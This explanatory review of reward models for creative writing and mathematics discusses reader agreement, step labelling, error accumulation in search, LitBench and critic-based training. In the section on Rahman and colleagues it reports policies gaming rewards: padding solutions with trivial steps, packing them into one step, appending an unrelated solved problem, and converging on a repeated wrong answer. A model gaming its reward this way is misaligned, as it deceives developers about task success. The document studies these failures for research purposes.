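The percentages for prompted text are converted from the published odds ratios. The experts agreed moderately or well with one another, while the general readers agreed only slightly more often than chance. The experts had also written the human excerpts, though none judged their own, so shared training may explain part of their agreement.

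Agreement looks weaker still among people rating published books. Rosenbusch and Korthals (2025), in *Are some books better than others?*, analysed 566,121 star ratings from Goodreads. Differences between books accounted for 3.5 per cent of the variation in ratings, and differences between readers for 30 per cent. Among people who rated and reviewed often, differences between books accounted for 7.7 per cent.

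The 30 per cent measures how generous each reader is overall, not differences in taste between readers, and generosity cancels out when one person compares two stories. But excluding it raises the book's share of the variation to only about 5 per cent. Most of the rest is a mix of readers' tastes for particular books and inconsistency, which the analysis cannot separate. Publishers had also rejected most weak manuscripts already, so the range of quality was probably much narrower than in *Art or Artifice?*.

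### Noise and taste

Disagreement between readers can be noise, as when one of them was tired or skimmed the ending and would choose differently on another day. It can also come from taste, in which case each reader would make the same choice every time.

Suppose 100 readers compare a farce with a quiet story and 60 choose the farce. Every reader might slightly prefer the farce but choose wrongly 40 per cent of the time, or 60 readers might always prefer the farce and 40 the quiet story. The labels would look the same. In the first case, more labels would strengthen the evidence that the farce is better. In the second, they would only measure the 60–40 split more precisely, and a reward model that gives each story a single score would still favour the farce for everyone. Asking the same readers again would distinguish the two cases, because only in the first would some of them change their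 answers.

The preferences for prompted text in Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon's study suggest differences in taste as well as noise. Random errors move a group's choices towards an even split, but they don't put two groups on opposite sides of it. If a developer pooled labels from both groups, the reward would depend on how many people from each had taken part. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) also provides evidence of differences in taste. Across several collections of judgments, it found stable groups of readers who valued different features of a text, and it concludes that a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification.

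Averaging has the same limitation. If differences between books account for 3.5 per cent of the variation in individual ratings, each book would need ratings from about 110 readers before those differences accounted for four-fifths of the variation in average ratings. That average would be stable, but it would reflect the mix of people who use Goodreads and might not suit any one kind of reader.

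### What a program can check

Programs can still check a good deal about a piece of creative writing. They can count words, confirm that a sonnet has 14 lines, look for required words and reject banned phrases. They can also catch some contradictions, such as a sister who is 41 in the first paragraph and 38 in the last. But not every contradiction is a mistake, since the sister may be lying about her age.

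A terrible story can pass all of these checks. For example, repeating "the sisters looked at the garage" for six hundred words would satisfy a test for length and required words. The checks also stop helping early in training, because a GRPO group gives no signal once every version in it passes.

A more ambitious approach is to write programs that approximate quality itself. Spangher and colleagues, in the study that included the mathematics answers, had language models write programs to measure named qualities across 42 prediction tasks in seven fields. One program estimated the shape of a plot from its paragraphing and from whether verbs became denser towards the end. This estimate may be informative for stories whose writers didn't know about the test, but a policy rewarded for it could raise its score just by adding verbs to the last paragraphs. Across the tasks, programs captured between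 13 and 80 per cent of the shared preference, meaning the part that the best trained model could predict.

On the Reddit forum WritingPrompts, programs combined with written criteria, which a language model applied, still predicted which stories readers had upvoted less accurately than a model trained on the stories themselves. The programs and criteria scored 0.665 and the trained model 0.792, where 0.5 is guessing, so the programs and criteria achieved 57 per cent of the trained model's improvement over guessing. The true gap may be smaller, because controlling for features unrelated to quality lowered the trained model's score by about 0.05.

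The missing part affects which story a program would select. When the two approaches picked different stories for the same prompt, the trained model's pick was the readers' favourite 1.5 times as often as the other approach's. Spangher and colleagues found no gap for best-of lists chosen by experts, so how hard it is to state what makes a story good seems to depend partly on who is choosing.

### The case that quality is learnable

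Fein and colleagues accept that creative writing cannot be verified objectively but argue that human judgments of it are "not arbitrary". They cite older psychological research in which expert readers agreed closely when ranking prose and poetry. If readers' choices follow a pattern, a model can learn it. Their best models, trained on pairs of Reddit stories, matched readers' preferences on 78 per cent of new pairs. Fein and colleagues call these models verifiers and expect them to guide future writing systems.

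This is good evidence that a model can learn something about creative quality even when there is no correct answer. The trained model's score of 0.792 on WritingPrompts also supports this, and even the general readers' low kappas are compatible with a weak shared preference. But such a model learns from one group of readers, so it also learns whatever influenced their judgements. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that upvotes also reflect humour, the time of posting and the author's reputation, and that their data reduce creative quality to a single scale.

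They also tested their best model on 144 pairs from *Art or Artifice?*, where it chose the preferred text 47 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. They caution that this and similar benchmarks consist largely of machine-written text, while they trained their model on stories by people. But a model used to train a policy would need to work on machine-written text, since that is all the policy produces.

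## How scores for single steps are learned, and how their errors add up

A process reward model learns from labeled reasoning steps. In mathematics, the labels first came from paid human graders, and later from software that completes each partial solution many times and counts how many completions reach the correct answer.

### Labels from people and from continuations

In the best-known human labelling effort, Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 step labels for 12,000 problems, or roughly 67 per problem (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025, *ScalePRM*). People can mark algebra without an answer key by checking whether each line follows from the one before. But the marking is expensive, and it is harder outside mathematics. Someone marking the garage story would have to judge whether its third paragraph helped, and writing experts agreed only weakly even on whether a finished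 story was coherent.

Math-Shepherd, a method that Peiyi Wang and colleagues published in 2024, labels solution steps without human markers. A language model completes each partial solution several times. The share of completions that reach the known answer is an estimate of the partial solution's value, and it becomes the label for that partial solution's last step.

Suppose that a rollout on the fraction problem has reached x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. The model completes it eight times from there, and six of the eight completions reach the correct answer, 14, so the estimated value is 0.75. The rollout's next line is 5x = 6x − 7, which has 7 where it should have 14. Of eight completions from this line, only two correct the error and reach 14. The estimated value has dropped to 0.25, so we can tell that the step did harm without reading it.

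Eight continuations give only a rough estimate. If the true chance of success is 0.75, the standard error of the fraction is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 8), or about 0.15. A fall of 0.5 is large compared with that error, but reliably detecting a fall of 0.05 would take several hundred continuations from each line. The label also depends on how the count is converted. Under one option in Math-Shepherd, a step is good if any continuation reaches the correct answer, so the faulty line above would be labelled good.

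The method doesn't need human markers, but it still needs a verifier, because the software counts the six successes by comparing each ending with 14. For eight continuations of the garage story, a judge or a reward model would have to pick out the successes. Averaging over the eight would reduce the effect of luck, but it would not remove a bias in the judge. If the judge overrates ornate prose, any opening that tends to lead to ornate prose gets too high a value, however many continuations the developer samples.

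### Scoring the change in value

A label of 0.25 describes the partial solution after the step, so it reflects the quality of all the earlier steps as well as that one. Suppose a clumsy step lowers the value of one partial solution from 0.9 to 0.85, and a clever step raises the value of another from 0.3 to 0.5. Scoring each step by the resulting value gives the clumsy step 0.85 and the clever one 0.5. In *Rewarding Progress* (2025), Setlur and colleagues proposed scoring the change in value instead, which gives −0.05 and +0.2.

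This matters in training because the policy controls how many steps it writes. If the reward for each step were the value of the position reached, the policy could restate the equation ten times at a value of 0.9 and collect 9 points without making progress. When the reward is the change in value, each restatement earns 0. Over a whole solution, the intermediate values cancel, so the changes add up to the final outcome minus the starting value, regardless of the number of steps.

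If the continuations come from the policy itself, the changes in value push training in the same direction as the outcome reward. Setlur and colleagues therefore measured progress with continuations from a different model, called a prover. The prover's strength has to suit the problem, because the success rate of a prover that always succeeds or always fails would not change after any step. This method still needs a known answer to check each continuation against.

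### Voting in place of an answer key

Rahman and colleagues tried to label steps without an answer key. One model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checked every solution step by step 16 times. Software took the majority verdict on each step and, from the 16 written checks, picked one that agreed with the majority on every step. The team trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter process model on the chosen checks. One gives only its verdicts on each step and on the whole solution, while the other also writes its reasons for each step.

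They tested both versions on ProcessBench, a collection of 3,400 solutions in which human experts have marked the first wrong step, if any. The score, F1, combines accuracy on correct solutions with accuracy on incorrect ones. The trained models in the table output verdicts without reasons.

| Source of the verdicts | F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o as a judge, without special training | 61.9 |
| Model trained on single checks | 63.9 |
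| Model trained on checks made with the known answer in view | 66.4 |
| Model trained on the majority of 16 checks, no known answer | 67.5 |

Voting did slightly better than the answer key. It also did better for the version that writes out its reasons, by 65.7 to 63.2, although that version scored lower overall. Rahman and colleagues think the key biased the checker, which tended to mark flawed steps as correct when the final answer was right and sound steps as incorrect when the final answer was wrong.

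The team also labelled 788 steps themselves, without seeing the automatic labels. Single checks matched their labels on 76 per cent of the steps, and the majority vote matched on 89 per cent. If 16 checks were each right 76 per cent of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time. The lower observed figure suggests that many mistakes recur across checks, and more votes cannot remove those. On the garage story, the checking model's biases would recur too, so sixteen votes for the paragraph with the striking metaphor might reflect only a bias towards metaphors. Rahman and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics and name open-ended tasks as future work.

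The version that writes out its reasons worked better as a reward. GRPO training with it raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter policy on six mathematics benchmarks from 34.5 to 47.4 per cent. The same policy reached 44.1 per cent with the version that gives no reasons and 43.9 per cent with training on known answers. Two of the benchmarks are so small that one more solved problem adds 3.3 points to the benchmark's score. But when each score is averaged over 16 attempts per problem, the gap between the written checks and the known answers is about the same, at 45.2 against 41.4 per cent. A learned checker therefore beat a verifier in a field where verifiers work well. The checker examined every step in writing, but the reward used only its yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution and a format check, rather than a sum of step scores.

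Voting did not work as a direct reward. When the policy was rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own 16 answers, its accuracy at first kept pace with training on known answers. After 150 updates, accuracy collapsed because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

Rewards that counted the step verdicts brought problems of their own. One formula was

reward = 0.4 × (steps marked correct / all steps) + 0.6 × final verdict

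where the final verdict is 1 or 0. A failed solution with three correct steps out of five earns 0.24. If the policy splits the three correct steps into 18 trivial ones and leaves the two wrong steps alone, it earns 0.36. Something like this happened in training, where a problem that had taken the policy 19 steps later took it 39. A different formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and the policy responded by packing whole solutions into a single step. When the team removed the format checks, policies learned to append an unrelated problem that they could already solve. The checker gave these responses full marks while accuracy on the real tests fell to nearly zero.

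The step verdicts worked best as a filter. In solutions with an above-average reward, the update reinforced only the steps marked correct, and in the others it discouraged only the steps marked incorrect. This reached 44.0 per cent on three of the benchmarks, compared with 41.1 per cent with the final verdict alone. But without a penalty for extra steps, the filter also made solutions longer and longer, and the checker found few of the errors in them.

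### Step scores for writing and for search queries

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R²-Write*, applied a process reward to writing. They first measured how much step-wise reasoning helps with writing. Turning on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode raised its score on a mathematics competition from 20.9 to 67.3, but its score on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks marked by a language model, rose only from 71.2 to 71.8. The model's reasoning on mathematics included much checking and backtracking, while its reasoning on writing tasks was mostly planning.

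Their process reward applies to reflections, which are passages of reasoning that identify a fault in the policy's draft and propose a fix. A judge decides whether the fault is worth fixing, whether the fix fits a rubric for the task, and whether the final text makes the fix. The reflection earns +1 if it passes all three tests and −1 otherwise. For example, if a reflection identifies the garage story's last line as explaining too much, but the final text keeps the line, the reflection earns −1. The process reward is the average score over all the reflections.

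The judge also compares the finished text with a reference text, and the answer reward is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. After a win or a tie, the total is

α × answer reward + (1 − α) × process reward

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. After a loss the total is 0, so a policy cannot earn reward for admirable reflections on a poor story. The rule has an odd side effect. A story that ties with the reference, but whose reflections all fail, gets 0.5α − (1 − α). This is negative whenever α is below two-thirds, so the story would have earned more by losing.

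The judge reads the final text before it scores the reflections, so it doesn't have to predict how an unfinished story will turn out. Because the reward requires the final text, it cannot guide a search through half-written stories.

The process reward helped modestly:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | WritingBench |
|---|---|
| None | 71.84 |
| Examples of reflection and revision | 80.71 |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning on the answer reward | 82.22 |
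| Examples, then reinforcement learning on both rewards | 83.80 |

Most of the improvement came from the examples. The process reward also shortened the reasoning by 20 per cent, which suggests that it discouraged pointless reflections. Liu and colleagues report that the quality of reflections rose from 0.660 to 0.805, but they measured it with the same three tests that the policy was trained on. On a translation benchmark, adding the process reward slightly raised accuracy and slightly lowered fluency.

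In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) assigned a reward to one intermediate action of a search assistant, rewriting a user's question as a search query. The assistant then retrieves documents and answers from them. Experts grade about 100 rewrites and explain their grades, and the explanations become a rubric with four weighted criteria. A judge gives each rewrite 0, 1 or 2 points on each criterion. The reward is "dense" in the sense that it takes many values between failure and success.

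The argument for such a reward comes from GRPO, which learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. If each of G rollouts succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail reward gives equal marks to the whole group with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

For p = 0.1 and G = 8 this is 0.43, so 43 per cent of such groups would be wasted. The problem was worse in practice:

| Reward for the rewritten query | Groups with unequal rewards | Answer among the top three documents |
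|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | | 71.9% |
| Pass or fail | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded retrieval score | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded retrieval score and rubric | 44.6% | 74.0% |

The graded retrieval score restored the learning signal, but the trained policy did no better than the user's original question. The rubric produced few additional groups with unequal rewards but improved retrieval by 2.1 points, so what the reward measured seems to have mattered more than how often it varied. The six-point gain that Bansal and colleagues emphasise is relative to the pass-or-fail run, which had made retrieval worse.

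The method also still relies partly on known answers. Its retrieval score, which made up 55 to 85 per cent of the combined reward, counts documents that contain a recorded answer, and no run used the rubric alone. The experiments used a public set of questions with recorded answers, although the method is intended for financial services.

### How small errors grow

A search applies the learned score at every step, so it has many chances to act on the same error. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect in an example simple enough to calculate. A policy writes strings of H letters, choosing a, b or c with equal probability each time. A string is good if it contains no c. After h letters without a c, the value of the partial string is (2/3)^(H − h), the probability that none of the remaining letters is c. Once a c appears, the value is 0.

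The aim is to produce good strings in the same proportions as the policy does, so a and b should be equally likely at each position. A program can do this one letter at a time by weighting each candidate letter by the policy's probability for it times the value of the extended string. With correct values, a and b get equal weights and c gets a weight of zero.

Suppose the learned score is 10 per cent too high for every partial string that ends in a, and otherwise correct. The weights for a and b are then 1.1 and 1, so the program picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 0.524. All its strings are still good, but a string of 100 letters has 52.4 a's on average instead of 50, an excess of half a standard deviation. A string of 2,500 letters has about 1,310 on average instead of 1,250, an excess of 2.4 standard deviations.

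Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Here only the number of a's distinguishes the two, and the normal approximation gives

distance ≈ 2Φ((p − 0.5)√H) − 1

where p is the probability of picking a, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

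| Letters in the string | Average number of a's | Distance from the right distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 52.4 | 0.19 |
| 800 | 419 | 0.50 |
| 2,500 | 1,310 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 5,238 | 0.98 |

The distance grows with the square root of the length until it approaches its maximum, so a string four times as long needs a score with half the error to stay equally close. This gives developers a reason to choose large steps. The garage story has perhaps ten paragraphs but around 800 tokens, so the same 10 per cent bias would cause far more distortion if the story were chosen token by token than if it were chosen paragraph by paragraph.

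A score can also fail by reflecting a step's quality too late. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the policy writes 0s and 1s, and strings with more 1s are better. The score for a partial string reflects every digit except the last. Both candidates for the next digit therefore get the same score, and the program chooses as if it had no scorer. The same delay could easily occur in fiction, since the value of a clue such as the receipt may become clear only in a later paragraph.

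### Backtracking at random

In both examples the program only moves forward. Once it has picked an a because of an inflated score, it compares only strings that share that a, so no later comparison can count against it. The remedy that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, an algorithm called VGB, allows the program to erase its last step. On each turn it stays where it is with probability one half, which is a technical device to make sure that the process settles down. Otherwise it makes a move, picking one of the following options at random, in proportion to their weights:

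- adding a particular next step, with a weight equal to the policy's probability of that step times the score of the extended text;
- erasing the last step, with a weight equal to the score of the current text.

Suppose an incomplete string of a's and b's has true value v. Adding another a or b raises the true value to 1.5v, because one fewer letter can go wrong. The policy picks each letter with probability 1/3, so adding b has a weight of 0.5v, and adding a has a weight of 0.55v because its score is inflated. If the current string ends in b, erasing that letter has a weight of v, so when the program moves, it erases with probability 1/2.05, or 48.8 per cent. If the string ends in a, erasing has a weight of 1.1v, and the probability rises to 1.1/2.15, or 51.2 per cent. The inflated score therefore makes the program more likely to add an a and also more likely to erase it afterwards.

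In the example with the late score, the same calculation shows that when the program moves, it erases a 0 about 65 per cent of the time and a 1 about 41 per cent. Because the score arrives after the program has chosen a digit, it only helps the program decide whether to erase that digit.

The two effects of an inflated score cancel exactly in the long run, so how often the program visits a finished text depends only on the policy's probability of writing it and the text's final reward. Errors in the scores of unfinished texts affect how long the search takes, but not the proportions in which it produces finished texts.

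The main guarantee assumes that the score of every unfinished text is within a factor of 1 + ε of its true value, and that the program has access to the exact reward of every finished text. The distribution of finished texts then comes as close to the right one as the developer likes, after a number of turns that grows roughly as H²(1 + ε)⁴. The program may stop at an unfinished text and have to start again, which raises the total to about H³, although a small change to the algorithm brings it back to H². This is much slower than moving straight ahead, which takes H steps. But writing whole strings and discarding the bad ones is impractical for long strings, since only about one in 400 quadrillion strings of 100 letters avoids c by luck.

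The garage story has no exact final reward, and Rohatgi and colleagues note that convergence to the right distribution is impossible without one. For this case they prove a weaker guarantee, which allows the final reward to be an estimate and requires the scores to be accurate only on average, over texts drawn from the right distribution. Most of the texts that should appear then keep at least a certain share of their proper probability. With 100 steps, an average error of 10 per cent and one text in ten exempted, the theorem permits the remaining texts to be about 58,000 times rarer than they should be. It therefore rules out errors that multiply with every step, but guarantees little about any particular story.

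The experiments used learned scores and mostly small tasks. On the letter game, backtracking stayed closer to the right distribution than generating without backtracking, and its advantage grew with string length. On a task of completing nested brackets, none of the rival methods and settings matched it on both accuracy and variety. In a third task, a small language model wrote test cases for a Python function. Backtracking came closer to the right spread of lengths, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2, but made no clear difference to the data types in the tests or the number of distinct tests.

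In the experiment closest to writing, the task was to produce a 32-token sentence without the letter e. GPT-4o-mini rated the sentences from backtracking as more coherent than those produced by blocking the letter during generation. Even this task had an exact final reward, because a program can check for the letter e. Backtracking usually took more computation than the simpler methods. To save time, the researchers stopped each run at the first finished text, a shortcut the theorems do not cover.

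### Outcome and process models across 14 subjects

Best-of-N selection must instead combine step scores into one reward for each finished attempt. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared that approach with scoring the attempt as a whole. They trained four kinds of reward model from the same starting models. Two were discriminative, returning a number directly, and two were generative, writing out a check before giving a verdict. They tested the models first on mathematics and then on multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects, including law and health.

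| Reward model | What it does | Best-of-N in mathematics | Best-of-N across 14 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative outcome | Scores the whole solution | Weakest | Level with discriminative process |
| Discriminative process | Scores each step; the lowest score counts | Better than discriminative outcome | Level with discriminative outcome |
| Generative outcome | Writes a check of the whole solution | Slightly ahead of generative process | Best |
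| Generative process | Writes a check of each step, stopping at the first error | Better than both discriminative models | Weakest |

The results in the mathematics column match Lightman and colleagues' earlier finding that step labels are more useful than outcome labels. Outside mathematics, step labels no longer had that advantage. The generative outcome model was the most robust, and the result held for attempts written by five different language models.

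Lee and colleagues attribute much of the change to solution length. Suppose a process model recognises a correct step 98 per cent of the time, its mistakes are independent, and it rejects any solution in which it finds an error. It will accept a flawless ten-step solution 82 per cent of the time, but a flawless 50-step solution only 36 per cent. They prove a more general version, in which a process model's squared error, on a logarithmic scale, grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. The proof assumes that every step contributes some minimum error and that errors at different steps are not too closely related. They also prove a limit for outcome models that does not depend on length.

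Their data support this explanation better for the generative process model than for the discriminative one. Across subjects, the generative model's advantage over majority voting shrank as solutions got longer (correlation −0.61), while the discriminative model's advantage was almost uncorrelated with length (−0.06).

Process models also have trouble with solutions that recover from a mistake, because they are trained on the assumption that every step after the first wrong one is also wrong. In ProcessBench, 15.3 per cent of solutions contain a wrong step but end with the right answer. The process models did especially badly on these solutions, and a larger process model did worse than a smaller one. However, some of these solutions may have reached the right answer by luck, as when a rollout expands a bracket wrongly and then doubles the result to get the right answer, 14. Rejecting such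 a solution is a correct judgement of its reasoning, but Lee and colleagues count it as an error.

The quality of the labels may matter as well. People labelled the steps for the mathematics experiments, but a language model labelled them for the 14 subjects. When the researchers deliberately corrupted some of the human labels, the discriminative process model got much worse. The generative one was less affected, but it trained mostly on short solutions. Its training examples were written checks of solutions, and the researchers kept a check only if it matched the labels at every step up to the first error. Checks of long solutions seldom passed this filter. Relaxing the filter and improving the labels let more examples through, but they were still too short and the results did not improve, so it is uncertain whether the filter caused the poor performance.

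In training runs by Rahman and colleagues, a process model that explained its step verdicts reached 41.1 per cent on three of the mathematics benchmarks, while an outcome model reached 33.5 per cent. The advantage seems to have come mostly from the written reasons and not from the step verdicts, because their process model without written reasons reached only 34.0 per cent. This does not necessarily contradict the result for the 14 subjects, since the successful outcome model of Lee and colleagues wrote out its check, whereas the outcome model of Rahman and colleagues answered yes or no without writing anything first. Writing out the check takes more than a hundred times as long, with the generative outcome model taking about 0.057 seconds per solution and the discriminative models about 0.0005.

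Process models may also improve outside mathematics if they learn to judge something other than correctness. *ContextPRM* (2025) describes a process model that learned to judge whether each step follows coherently from its context, and reports consistent gains in non-mathematical subjects where earlier models had struggled. Coherence seems closer than correctness to what a scorer of fiction would need to judge, though a story can be coherent from one paragraph to the next and still fail to develop.

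## Reward models trained on readers' preferences

Most readers could say which of two finished versions of the garage story they prefer, though few could say how much its third paragraph is worth. A reward model learns from pairs of texts labelled with such preferences and can then score any single text.

### From choices to scores

Readers supply choices, not scores, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of choosing A over B depend only on the difference between their scores:

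P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. If version A of the garage story scores 1.2 and version B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the probability is 0.69. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

Fein and colleagues built such a model by adding a layer to an ordinary language model that turns its internal state at the end of a text into one number. Training then adjusts all the weights to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the readers' choice. If readers chose A in the example, the loss is 0.37. If they chose B, the loss is 1.17, and the update pushes the two scores more than twice as hard as it would have for A, because the model had given B a probability of only 0.31.

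Adding 5 to every score would leave all the preference probabilities unchanged, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. The shift wouldn't affect best-of-N selection or GRPO, but a developer can't use the score to tell whether the best of 16 stories is any good.

### What a single score leaves out

Suppose again that 60 of 100 readers choose the farce about the lawnmower over the quiet story. The Bradley-Terry model can represent this split exactly, with a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Like the labels, the scores don't show whether the split comes from noise or from taste.

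Some patterns of taste don't fit any set of scores. Add a ghost story, and suppose that the readers fall into three equal groups:

- the first ranks the farce above the quiet story and the quiet story above the ghost story;
- the second ranks the quiet story first, then the ghost story, then the farce;
- the third ranks the ghost story first, then the farce, then the quiet story.

Two-thirds of readers prefer the farce to the quiet story, two-thirds prefer the quiet story to the ghost story, and two-thirds prefer the ghost story to the farce. The model fits these preferences best by giving all three stories the same score, which predicts an even split for every pair, the same prediction it would make if readers had no preferences.

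### LitBench

Fein and colleagues collected their pairs from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in response to a prompt and others upvote the ones they like. LitBench has 43,827 pairs for training, all from before 2023, and 2,480 later pairs for testing. The test stories average 550 words, close to the length of the garage story.

Raw upvote counts are a poor guide to preference, so the researchers filtered the data. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose counts differed by less than 25 per cent. An older story has had more time to collect votes, so they kept a pair only if the story with more upvotes was also the later one. The preferred story was longer in 65 per cent of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories were preferred equally often.

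The filtering mattered more than the amount of data. A small model trained on 395,000 pairs without the rule about dates levelled off at 65 per cent agreement with the test labels. Another small model, trained on 1.03 million pairs that followed the rule but had no correction for length, reached 70 per cent and strongly preferred the longer story in most cases.

With the filtered data, the researchers compared Bradley-Terry models with language models that read both stories and name the better one.

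| Model | Trained on LitBench pairs | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model (Llama, 8 billion parameters) | Yes | 78% |
| Language model that answers "A" or "B" | Yes | 78% |
| Language model that reasons first, then answers | Yes | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 70% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | No | 58% |

Before training, the small model did not do much better than guessing, but afterwards it outperformed every untrained judge in the comparison. With 2,480 test pairs, the standard error is below one percentage point, so its five-point lead over Claude is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the lead may depend on how the judge is prompted. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured 76 per cent on LitBench for both the same Claude model and OpenAI's GPT-5.

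The poor result for reasoning is surprising, since writing out reasons usually helps in mathematics. Fein and colleagues suggest that it adds noise to judgements of narrative quality. A simpler possible explanation is the model's training. It learned to reason by imitating explanations from GPT-4.1, which agreed with readers only 70 per cent of the time when it acted as a judge.

### The test on new stories

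To test the scores on machine-written stories, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and scored them with the best Bradley-Terry model. They showed the highest- and lowest-scoring stories to 46 crowd workers in the United States and Britain, and 10 to 13 workers judged each pair.

The workers chose the model's favourite 56.4 per cent of the time. The preprint by Fein and colleagues gave slightly different figures, 57 per cent against 41, and described them as a disagreement rate of about 40 per cent. It also reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on this test.

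The researchers take the result as confirmation that the model generalises to new stories. It does seem to generalise a little, but they tested it on the easiest comparison, the best of 64 stories against the worst. Even then, the workers chose as if the two Bradley-Terry scores differed by only 0.26. Readers would presumably split almost evenly between two stories from the middle of the ranking, and a GRPO update also depends on comparisons like that.

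As on *Art or Artifice?*, the model scored near chance on three other writing benchmarks that Fein and colleagues tried, with results between 48 and 54 per cent. On a fourth, which tests imitation of an author's style, it scored 67 per cent.

### What upvotes measure

The label on a LitBench pair records which story got more upvotes, not a direct choice between the two. Readers upvote stories one at a time, and someone who upvoted one story may never have opened the other. The rule about dates removes one unfair advantage, but not the advantage an author gets from having many followers.

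To find out what distinguished the preferred stories, Fein and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a text's numerical representation into a small number of features that people can try to name. A simple model using only 32 of these features correctly predicted the preferred story in 61.2 per cent of unseen pairs. Stories did better if they included a character's inner thoughts, commentary on their own storytelling or witty dialogue, and worse if they included long explanations of an invented world. Fein and colleagues also read 50 pairs themselves and found that winning stories often had a twist or a good joke, while grammatical errors seldom explained a loss.

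The researchers see the features as evidence that upvotes reflect the quality of writing, but some of the features look more like local taste. The published feature with the largest weight lowers a story's score for sustained first-person narration, and another raises it for warm family relationships. The garage story would score higher because of its subject and lower if one of the sisters told it, although plenty of excellent stories have a first-person narrator. The researchers add that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and that the benchmark reflects their consensus.

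Other sources of labels have different problems. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained a story reward model on about 100,000 pairs, but only about 6,000 of them compare two human stories by how many people read them. In about 30,000 others, the rejected text is a human story that a language model deliberately damaged, for example by changing the ending. About 10,000 pairs compare two machine-written continuations, one of them by a model that had seen the human author's continuation. In the rest, one language model chose between stories that language models had written.

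This model picked the best of four stories 75.0 per cent of the time on their test. The best existing model, GPT-4o, scored 66.3 per cent, and several general-purpose reward models scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Xia and colleagues also found that existing reward models tend to score machine-written stories above human ones, a serious fault in a reward meant to make machine writing more like good human writing. However, four language models produced most of the test's rankings. People checked the results and ranked the stories themselves only when the models' rankings differed strongly. A high score therefore partly measures agreement with other language models.

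### Critics that explain before they decide

A Bradley-Terry model outputs a score without an explanation. The alternative is a critic, which researchers usually call a generative reward model. It writes a comparison of two texts and then judges which is better.

Critics can be trained much as models are trained on mathematics. The garage story has no correct answer, but when readers have compared two versions of it, the version they preferred can serve as the correct answer for the critic. A program can then reward the critic when its verdict matches the readers' choice. Some papers describe creative writing as having "verifiable rewards" in this sense. The program verifies a prediction about readers, and the critic still has to judge new stories without a label.

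Jia and colleagues built the critic for Writing-Zero, a system for Chinese writing tasks, starting with about 10,000 writing pairs from a larger in-house collection. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write critiques for 1,000 of the pairs, showing it each pair in both orders. They kept the 500 pairs for which Claude agreed with the preference label both times, and used those critiques to teach a 32-billion-parameter model the format. Reinforcement learning then rewarded this model for giving the preferred text the higher of two scores between 0 and 10. When the scores differed by less than two points, the reward for a correct verdict was proportionally smaller.

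A critic that compares pairs doesn't supply the separate score for each attempt that GRPO needs. Jia and colleagues' answer is a training method called Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO):

1. The policy writes a group of attempts at the same prompt.
2. The program picks one of them at random as the reference.
3. The critic compares every attempt with the reference.
4. An attempt that beats the reference gets +1, and any other gets −1.
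5. The program uses these numbers directly as the advantages.

Suppose the program picks B as the reference from the four garage stories above. Story D beats it and gets +1, while story A loses and gets −1. If the program had picked D, the others would all have got −1, and the rewards wouldn't show how A and B compare. BRPO discards such lopsided groups. In a group of 16, it drops the prompt when the rewards add up to more than 9 or less than −9, which happens when the reference is one of the best or worst few.

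The reference is always as good as the policy's current work, so the standard rises as the policy improves. But BRPO gives every win the same +1, whatever the margin. A story that scores 7.1 against a reference at 7.0 gets the same reward as one that scores 9, so a close result decided by noise affects the update as much as a clear one.

### A less accurate critic that trained a better writer

Jia and colleagues also trained a scalar reward model, which returns only a number, on all 200,000 pairs in their collection. On a test of cultural and creative writing, it agreed with human preferences 64.7 per cent of the time. The critic agreed 57.5 per cent of the time, or 59.2 per cent with a vote over eight critiques. The critic's training had stopped early because the software was discarding more than 95 per cent of the prompts, since the critic's attempts at each of these were either all correct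 or all wrong.

Training with the critic nevertheless seems to have worked better. The table shows the results of training the same starting model, Qwen3-32B-Base, with each reward. The last column gives the average length of the passages in which the policy explained or praised its own work, as a share of the average response length.

| Training | WritingBench | In-house test | Self-explanation |
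|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 1.23 | |
| Scalar model with GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 | 22% |
| Critic with BRPO (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 | 4% |

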